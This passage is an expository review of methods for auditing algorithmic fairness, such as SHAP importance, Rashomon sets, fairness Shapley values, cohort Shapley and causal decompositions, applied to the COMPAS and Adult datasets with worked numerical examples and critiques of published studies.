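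A feature that is important for accuracy is sometimes also important for the gap. In the original model that Begley and colleagues trained on Adult, marital status contributed most to accuracy and also contributed heavily to the gap. They could tell only because they calculated contributions to the gap separately, with a Shapley method for disparity.

Averaging over the whole population also hides effects on small groups. If a model adds b to the output of everyone in a group that makes up a share p of the population, the average absolute SHAP value of group membership is

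2p(1 − p)b.

Asian and Pacific Islander people make up 3.1 per cent of the Adult dataset. Suppose one feature lowered the log-odds of a favourable prediction by 1 for everyone in this group and nobody else, which would cut a 50 per cent chance to 27 per cent. The feature's average absolute SHAP value across the dataset would be only 0.06, less than a tenth of the value for marital status in the network above. Someone reading the ranking would probably dismiss the feature, even though it seriously harmed everyone in the group.

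Features can also have large importance when there is no gap between groups. Mougan and colleagues construct a model that adds two features. In one group, the first feature is around −2 and the second around 2, and in the other group these values are swapped. The sums have the same distribution in both groups, so the demographic parity difference is zero. Yet each feature strongly affects the predictions and identifies a person's group almost perfectly. Mougan and colleagues consider this unequal treatment because the features contribute differently to each group's scores. They propose detecting it by training a classifier to predict people's groups from their SHAP values.

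### Equally accurate models disagree

An importance score describes one trained model, and another model that predicts equally well may depend on other features. This can happen when someone merely retrains the same model with a different random seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated and equally useful, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

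- it matches what the model does;
- it stays the same after retraining;
- it puts every pair of features in order.

If two features are interchangeable, training can give more weight to either, so equally good models can differ in which one they rely on more. A ranking that matches each model must therefore change between models, while a fixed ranking must either tie the two features or be wrong about some of the models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had unstable rankings.

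Caraker and colleagues apply this to audits. Suppose zip code is a proxy for race, income is not, and the two are correlated and about equally important. An audit of a single model will rank zip code above income about half the time, so they conclude that such an audit is a coin toss. That is true if the auditor wants to know what models trained on this data generally depend on, but less so if the audit is of the one model a lender uses, because the ranking may describe that model correctly. The theorem also concerns only which of two features ranks higher, so an auditor could still find that zip code matters a good deal in every version of the model. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is unstable.

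Other researchers look at a *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models of a given type that predict almost equally well, instead of a few retrained models. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) studied such sets using ProPublica's file of 7,214 defendants. The models predicted rearrest within two years from six yes-or-no features, including whether the defendant was Black, whether they were under 20 and whether they had any prior offences.

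Among the good logistic regressions, reliance on race ranged from 1 to about 1.05 and reliance on prior history from 1 to about 1.13. The models that relied most on race had a reliance on prior history of only 1.025 to 1.075, and those that relied most on prior history relied less on race. Dong and Rudin conclude that race tends to be important only when prior history is not, and they found a similar pattern in decision trees.

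The pattern is weak. Dong and Rudin describe the slope in their chart as slight, and shuffling race never raised the error by more than about 5 per cent. Their coding treats a defendant with one prior offence the same as a defendant with twenty, which may have increased how much race adds to the prediction. Still, the trade-off suggests that race and prior history carry some of the same information about rearrest, so a model can use more of one and less of the other. Someone who trained a single model from this set could correctly report that race matters to it or that it does not, depending on the model.

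The trade-off does not show why the two features overlap. Dong and Rudin imagine a world where past offending makes future offending more likely regardless of race, but courts are more likely to convict people who are young or Black. In their view, good models of recidivism in that world might rely mainly on race, on age or on prior history. The courts' behaviour would be the source of the racial difference in criminal records, but it could not appear in a ranking because no column records it.

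### Reliance on race in the COMPAS score

Dong and Rudin's results concern models of rearrest, so we can learn little from them about Northpointe's own score. Fisher and colleagues studied the score for violent reoffending. They trained a flexible model to imitate it on data from 500 of 3,373 Black and white defendants, then used the rest to find how much a good imitation could rely on two sets of features. They called age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony "admissible", and race and sex "inadmissible". They counted a model as good if its squared error was at most about 10 per cent higher than their reference model's.

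| Features | Reliance of the reference model | Range over all good models | Error after retraining without them, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.87 |

The lower end of the range for race and sex means that at least one model that imitates the score well uses neither. The upper end means that shuffling both columns raises no good model's squared error by more than 56 per cent, or its typical error by more than about 25 per cent. Every good model relies more than that on age and criminal history. Retraining without race and sex reduced the error on new data by 6 per cent. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one.

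Whether a reliance of 1.56 is modest depends on how many points it corresponds to. Suppose a model of a ten-point score typically misses by 2 points, so its squared error is 4, and it adds one point to the score of every Black defendant. If the groups are the same size, shuffling race changes the recorded race of half the defendants and shifts their predictions by a point. When the model's errors average zero in each group, this raises the squared error by 0.5, to 4.5. The reliance is then 4.5/4, or 1.125, even though the model scores otherwise identical defendants of different races one point apart. In this example, a reliance of 1.56 would correspond to a gap of about 2.1 points. The range that Fisher and colleagues found therefore rules out race and sex as the main drivers of the score, but it does not rule out a difference large enough to matter to a defendant.

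Fisher and colleagues' conclusion about COMPAS also needs an assumption they cannot test with the data. Nobody outside the company knows the formula, so they assume that at least one good imitation relies on race, sex and their unmeasured proxies as much as COMPAS does. The conclusion depends just as much on which features they class as admissible. They acknowledge that prior misdemeanour convictions may act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups. Any such effect counts towards the range of 1.77 to 3.61 for admissible features. The range for race and sex limits only what those two features add to a model that already has age, prior offences and the charge.

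A range from lowest to highest importance also does not show how common each kind of model is, since a feature might be essential to only one good model in a thousand. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) therefore also counts how often each feature appears. It examines 2,003 good models of rearrest on COMPAS, each made of simple if-then rules, and finds that a random sample of 400 gives nearly the same results as the full set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a method that repeats the analysis on many resampled versions of the data, so that the result does not depend on a few particular people. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the approach to datasets that lack a relevant variable, such as COMPAS, which is missing most of the questionnaire answers behind the score.

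### Testing a claim about race in Adult

Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari trained a network on Adult as part of FairLint-DL, a tool that checks datasets for bias inside a code editor. Race was one of the network's inputs and had an average SHAP value of only 0.010. But the network's demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564, meaning that it predicted a high income for one racial group 56 per cent as often as for the other. They inferred that race affects the predictions indirectly through correlated features, and called this a form of proxy discrimination.

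The SHAP value suggests that the network hardly used the race column. If the network treated race as a binary variable (white or not white), an average of 0.010 would correspond to a difference of about 0.04 in the log-odds of a high-income prediction, or about 4 per cent in the odds.

The parity ratio is harder to interpret because incomes in Adult already differ by race. *FairTest* (2015) reports that 88 per cent of Black people in the file earn $50,000 or less, compared with 75 per cent of white people. The shares who earn more are therefore 12 and 25 per cent, a ratio of 0.48. Comparing white people with everyone else, as the tool probably did, gives a ratio of roughly 0.6. A model that predicted every income correctly would have a similar ratio, even if it used no proxy for race.

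The estimate is also noisy. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari calculated their fairness results on 500 people, of whom only about 72 would be non-white. If the network predicted a high income for 20 per cent of white people, a ratio of 0.564 would mean about eight such predictions among the non-white people. One more such prediction would raise the ratio to about 0.63. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.3 to 1.1.

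Even precise importance values could not establish proxy discrimination. In the earlier linear example, the outcome was 2s + x, and a model trained without the protected attribute s learned 0.8 + 1.4x. If the outcome in a second population really were 0.8 + 1.4x for everyone, whatever their group, and x differed between the groups by the same amount, a model trained on that population would be identical. It would have the same SHAP values and the same gap of 1.4, so nothing calculated from the model alone can distinguish the two cases. Yet in the first population, 0.4 of the gap exists only because x reveals group membership, while in the second, x is an ordinary predictor that happens to differ between groups.

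Unlike in this example, the network had access to race, which counts against the proxy reading. A feature gains extra weight as a stand-in mainly when the protected attribute is missing, so if race had predicted income beyond what the other columns did, the network would probably have used it directly. It barely used race, and this fits better with features that predict income in their own right and differ by race. This is not conclusive, because a network can put weight on a column such as native country that it could equally have put on race. Tschantz's ridge regression example showed that a training method that discourages large weights will split weight between correlated columns.

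The tool calculates another score by changing a person's age, race, sex and native country, averaging the model's predictions, and taking the entropy of the average. By this score, 96 per cent of the people tested faced discrimination. But as the paper writes the formula, someone the model gives a 30 per cent chance of a high income regardless of these attributes would score 0.88 bits, far above the tool's threshold of 0.1. The score therefore measures the model's uncertainty as well as the influence of protected attributes. It also keeps the other features fixed, so it cannot detect proxies among them.

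Two further checks would help. The first is to retrain the network without race and see whether the weight on other features rises, as the weight on marital status and relationship did when Begley and colleagues suppressed sex. The second is to apply the Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy, which Sharma also discusses, and test whether a feature such as education still predicts income among people of the same race. Neither check would explain why Black and white Americans differed in schooling, work and marriage in 1994, so a feature could pass both and still carry the effects of past discrimination into the predictions.

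## Methods that divide the disparity itself among features

In the lending example, savings ranked first by importance although four neighbourhood columns produced the whole gap between the groups. Several methods avoid this mistake by dividing the gap itself among the features, but they remain a minority. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) found that most research on explaining unfairness looks for the smallest change to a person's features that would reverse a decision, and compares how large a change each group needs. Only a couple of the surveyed methods used Shapley values.

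### Fairness Shapley values

Ordinary SHAP values divide one person's prediction among the features. Begley and colleagues kept the Shapley formula but changed the quantity it divides. Suppose men make up a share p₀ of the people in the data and women a share p₁, and f(x) is the predicted chance of a favourable outcome. The new quantity is

g = f(x)/p₀ for a man and g = −f(x)/p₁ for a woman.

The average of g over everyone equals the men's average prediction minus the women's. The value of a set of features is the average of g when each person keeps their own values for those features and gets the values of randomly chosen people for the rest. A person's weight always depends on their actual sex, even when the sex column holds someone else's value.

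If no feature keeps its own value, everyone gets the same average prediction and the gap is zero. If every feature does, the gap is the model's full gap. The shares must therefore add up as follows:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = average prediction for men − average prediction for women.

This sum is the demographic parity difference for a lender that approves each applicant at random, with probability equal to the model's prediction. For a lender with a fixed cut-off, an analyst can use the yes-or-no decision as f, and the shares then add up to the gap in approval rates.

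Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a full-time job and a deposit, and half the applicants are women. Among men, 80 per cent have a full-time job and 60 per cent have a deposit. Among women, the figures are 40 and 50 per cent. If jobs and deposits are unrelated within each sex, the lender approves 48 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, a gap of 28 percentage points.

1. Let people keep their own job status but give each a random person's deposit status. Since 55 per cent of all applicants have a deposit, the lender would approve 44 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women. The job column alone produces a gap of 22 points.
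2. Restore the deposits. The gap rises to 28 points, so deposits add 6.
3. Repeat in the opposite order. Deposits alone produce a gap of 6 points, and jobs then add 22.

The job column's share is 22 points and the deposit column's is 6. Both orders give the same shares here, but in general the results differ, and each share is the average over all orders.

Because the weight depends only on a person's sex, a feature's share can be computed more simply as its average SHAP value for men minus its average for women.

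Because the features' shares must add up to the total disparity, a gap is harder to hide. When Begley and colleagues suppressed the sex column, the shares of its proxies rose and the total barely changed. In the lending example, savings has a share of zero.

But each share still goes to the feature that carries the gap, not to the cause of the gap. The job column gets 22 points whether employers turned women away or women preferred part-time work. The shares also combine a feature's own effect with the effect it picks up as a proxy. In the earlier linear example, the method gives x the whole gap of 1.4, including the 0.4 that x picks up as a proxy for the missing protected attribute.

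### Shares that cancel

A small total disparity can also be the sum of large shares that cancel out. Begley and colleagues trained a correction that removed most of the gap between men and women in their Adult model. In the corrected model, the shares of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other features.

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, built a method around such offsetting. It has two stages:

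1. Treat men and women as the players in the Shapley formula, and divide the model's performance between them. The difference between their shares is the gap in performance, measured relative to a random classifier.
2. Divide each group's share among the features, and subtract the women's figure for each feature from the men's.

They applied it to the gap in true positive rates between men and women on Adult, using a classifier with four features. The gap was 24 percentage points, and their figures imply that the model identified about 84 per cent of high-earning men and 60 per cent of high-earning women.

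| Feature | Men's share | Women's share | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | 22 |
| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | 14 |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | 3 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −15 |

Age and hours widened the gap, while marital status narrowed it. Education's contribution was not statistically significant, and it changed sign under some of the four related formulas tested in place of the Shapley formula. Age and hours widened the gap under all five formulas.

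The result for marital status does not necessarily contradict Begley and colleagues' finding that it contributed heavily to the gap. They divided the gap in predictions between all men and all women, whereas this analysis covers only people who earn more than $50,000. Few women in Adult are married, which lowers the predictions for women as a whole. Among high earners, marital status may still help the model identify women it would otherwise miss.

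A classifier can thus have no overall gap while individual features still affect the groups differently. When Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied a standard correction for unequal error rates, however, the gap fell to about 2 points and the differences for individual features nearly vanished too. In their results, much of the change came from identifying fewer high-earning men. The rate for men fell from 84 to about 69 per cent, while the rate for women rose only from 60 to 66.

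### Equal SHAP values for every feature

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proved that two groups can have different distributions of predictions even when every feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups. It also proved that the groups can have the same distribution of predictions when the SHAP values of at least one feature are distributed differently.

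The proof uses the earlier coin-flip example, in which neither flip alone reveals a person's group. People whose flips match form group A, and everyone else forms group B. The model subtracts the second flip from the first, with each coded as 0 or 1, so each feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups. Yet the model outputs 0 for everyone in group A and either 1 or −1 for everyone in group B. A lender that approved applicants with outputs above 0.5 would approve half of group B and nobody in group A. For the reverse case, Mougan Navarro uses the earlier model with swapped feature values. Its predictions have the same distribution in both groups, but its SHAP values differ sharply between them.

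The sum rule still holds here because it concerns averages, and the average output is 0 in both groups. If one divides the gap in approvals instead of the gap in outputs, each flip gets half of the 50 points. The two flips form a complex proxy, and the Shapley formula splits their joint effect evenly.

A stricter test does guarantee equal predictions. If a person's SHAP values are jointly independent of their group, so is the sum of those values, and hence the prediction. Mougan and colleagues call this condition equal treatment, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same definition. Mougan and colleagues tested for it on the Folktables income task by training one classifier to predict race from a model's SHAP values and another to predict it from the model's outputs. The SHAP values distinguished the racial groups better, and education contributed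 more to this than hours worked did. In artificial data, the test was unaffected by a feature that revealed the group but that the model did not use, so it measures proxy use and not merely a feature's capacity to act as a proxy. Failing the test is not evidence of a disparity, as the model with swapped feature values shows.

### Dividing information about the protected attribute

The Shapley formula can also divide mutual information. Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, measure disparity as the mutual information between the protected attribute and the decision, in bits. They compare two ways of dividing it:

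- **Changing the inputs:** replace some features with constants and measure how much information about the attribute the decision loses.
- **Shared information:** measure how much of the information about the attribute is present both in the decision and in a set of features. In the split described earlier, this is the part that both hold. Measuring it requires no access to the model.

A college admissions example illustrates the difference. In it, group membership and ability are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and two course scores depend on them in different ways.

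| First score | Second score | Decision | Disparity (bits) | Shares from changing inputs | Shares from shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group + ability | Group + ability | First score | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Group + ability | Ability | First − second | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Group | Ability | 1 if the scores differ | 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |

When the two scores are identical, changing the inputs correctly shows that the decision uses only the first. But if a college then dropped the first score and retrained its model on the second, the same disparity would return. Dividing the shared information equally between the scores would have revealed this risk.

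In the middle row, the second score alone can't be used to predict group membership, but subtracting it from the first gives group membership exactly. Both methods assign part of the disparity to the second score. In the last row, the college admits high scorers from one group and low scorers from the other, so its decisions alone can't be used to predict group membership. Only the method that changes inputs detects that the college uses group membership.

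The shares that the shared-information method gives to features can add up to less than the disparity. The remainder is information about a person's group that entered the decision through something other than the recorded columns, such as an interviewer. Dutta and colleagues tested their method only on artificial admissions data. The number of feature sets to examine doubles with each added column.

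### Credit for a column the model never received

Methods that change a model's inputs must give zero attribution to any feature the model doesn't receive. They also need access to the model, which Northpointe does not allow. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) avoids both problems by using only the recorded scores. The value of a set of features for a defendant is the average score of everyone in the dataset who matches that defendant on those features. The method therefore never creates combinations such as women recorded as husbands.

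They applied it to 5,278 Black and white defendants and counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The table divides the racial gaps in predictions and in actual rearrests among the features, using the group averages they report. A positive figure means the feature widens the gap.

| Feature | Share of the gap in predictions | Share of the gap in rearrests |
|---|---|---|
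| Race | 0.168 | 0.080 |
| Prior offences | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Age | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Charge degree | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Sex | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.246 | 0.135 |

Race is assigned about two-thirds of the gap in predictions, although it is not an input to the score, and prior offences are assigned about a sixth. This is not evidence that Northpointe used race, because race is also assigned well over half of the gap in rearrests, which no risk score produced.

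Race receives such a large share of the gap partly because of how the method assigns credit. Once a defendant's race is known, learning other features cannot change the average difference between the groups, so prior offences can receive credit only in the orders where they come before race. If the file had only these two columns and the score depended on prior offences alone, race would still receive half the gap. Its actual share is larger, which suggests that the other four columns, in the broad bands used here, account for only part of the gap. Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, because a variable missing from the file could change the size or even the sign of these effects.

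### A causal decomposition of COMPAS

None of these methods separates the ways race might become linked with rearrest. A causal decomposition tries to do so by assuming a graph of which variables affect which others. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) compared the approaches on a random forest that imitated COMPAS's violence score. For high-scoring defendants, race got more credit when the calculation assumed that race affects prior offences and charge degree than when it treated the features as independent. Only the causal version counts the effect of race on the score through a person's record. Age and prior offences generally got the most credit in both versions.

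Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, published a causal analysis of rearrest in October 2026. In their graph, race, sex and age affect the number of prior offences and the charge degree, and all five affect rearrest within two years. Prior offences and charge degree are therefore mediators. The calculation for race works as follows:

1. Simulate a defendant by drawing race, sex and age, then a record and charge that depend on them, then an outcome.
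2. Redraw race but keep every other random draw the same. The new race can change the record, the charge and the outcome.
3. Divide the variance of the difference between the two outcomes by twice the variance of the outcome. The result is 0 if redrawing race never matters and 1 if the new outcome is unrelated to the old one.

The scores were 0.128 for age, 0.050 for race and 0.034 for sex. Each is the share of the variation in rearrest among all defendants that the feature explains, so the score for race does not mean that race explains 5 per cent of the racial gap. The three features together scored 0.166, less than the sum of their separate scores, because their effects overlap. In separate analyses by age group, the score for race rose from 0.035 among defendants under 25 to 0.100 among those over 45.

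Xiong and Gao deliberately omitted mediators, the variables through which group membership affects the outcome, from an accompanying regression. Suppose unequal policing gives one racial group an average of two prior arrests and another group one, each prior arrest raises the chance of rearrest by 5 points, and the first group faces a 3-point higher chance for other reasons. The total difference is 8 points, but a regression that controls for prior arrests estimates only the 3-point difference between people of different races with the same record.

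The regression without mediators shows the raw differences most simply. Among men aged 25 to 45, it implies rearrest rates of 53 per cent for Black defendants and 43 per cent for white defendants. Its significance tests are less trustworthy, because Xiong and Gao tried 24 sets of reference groups and chose the one that produced the most significant coefficients.

They also recalculated the scores after removing mediators from the graph, and once with a simpler linear method of estimating the relationships.

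| Version | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 0.128 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Without charge degree | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Without prior offences | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.031 |
| Without either | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Full graph, linear method | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Age ranks first in every row, but its score is 2.6 times that of race with the full graph and only 1.3 times without prior offences. The defendants are the same in each case, so the difference comes from the assumptions. Switching to the linear method has a much larger effect, cutting the score for race by over 90 per cent. The ranking of the three variables is therefore better supported than any of the numbers.

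In all the versions, the simulation also draws race and age independently, although Black defendants in the file are younger on average. The graph in each version leaves out unmeasured causes, such as neighbourhood poverty, that could affect both a person's record and the chance of rearrest. Xiong and Gao acknowledge that their graph does not capture every social or legal mechanism. At least the linear version uses the 7,214-person file with the inflated rearrest rate.

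### Can race be a cause?

Some researchers reject the idea of redrawing a defendant's race. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that a cause must be something one could in principle change for a given person. A drug meets this condition but race doesn't, so a difference between racial groups is an association, not an effect of race.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu raise a different objection, arguing that social position and treatment by others are part of what it means to belong to a racial group, rather than separate consequences of a trait. On this view, one cannot change a defendant's race while holding everything else about them fixed, because much of the rest is part of race. The arrow from race to prior offences would then misdescribe the relationship.

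One reply is to study how people respond to perceived race, which an experimenter can change. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned white- or Black-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more callbacks. This method works for a single decision but is much harder to apply to a criminal record, which reflects years of encounters with police and courts.

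The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson offer another reply, which is to imagine changing the mediator instead of race. One can ask how much of the racial gap in rearrest would remain if Black defendants had the same distribution of prior offences as white defendants. The answer still depends on having measured the common causes of prior offences and rearrest. Someone who accepts Holland's objection can still use Xiong and Gao's scores to describe a simulated population, but not as the effect of race on a defendant.

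The methods give different answers about prior offences because they ask different questions.

| Method | Question | Main assumptions | Prior offences in COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Shapley values | Which features carry the model's gap? | Access to the model; mixed feature values are meaningful | Probably a large share in a model of rearrest, whatever made records differ |
| Two-stage group Shapley | Which features widen or narrow a chosen gap? | As above, plus a suitable baseline | Could widen one gap and narrow another |
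| Information split | Which features share information about race with the decision? | Enough data for every combination of features | Likely a share, even if the score does not use them |
| Cohort Shapley | What does knowing a feature tell us about the score? | Enough people who match on each set of features | About a sixth of the gap; race gets two-thirds |
| Causal decomposition | How much does rearrest vary with race through every path? | The graph is right; race can be a cause | A mediator that may carry part of race's effect |
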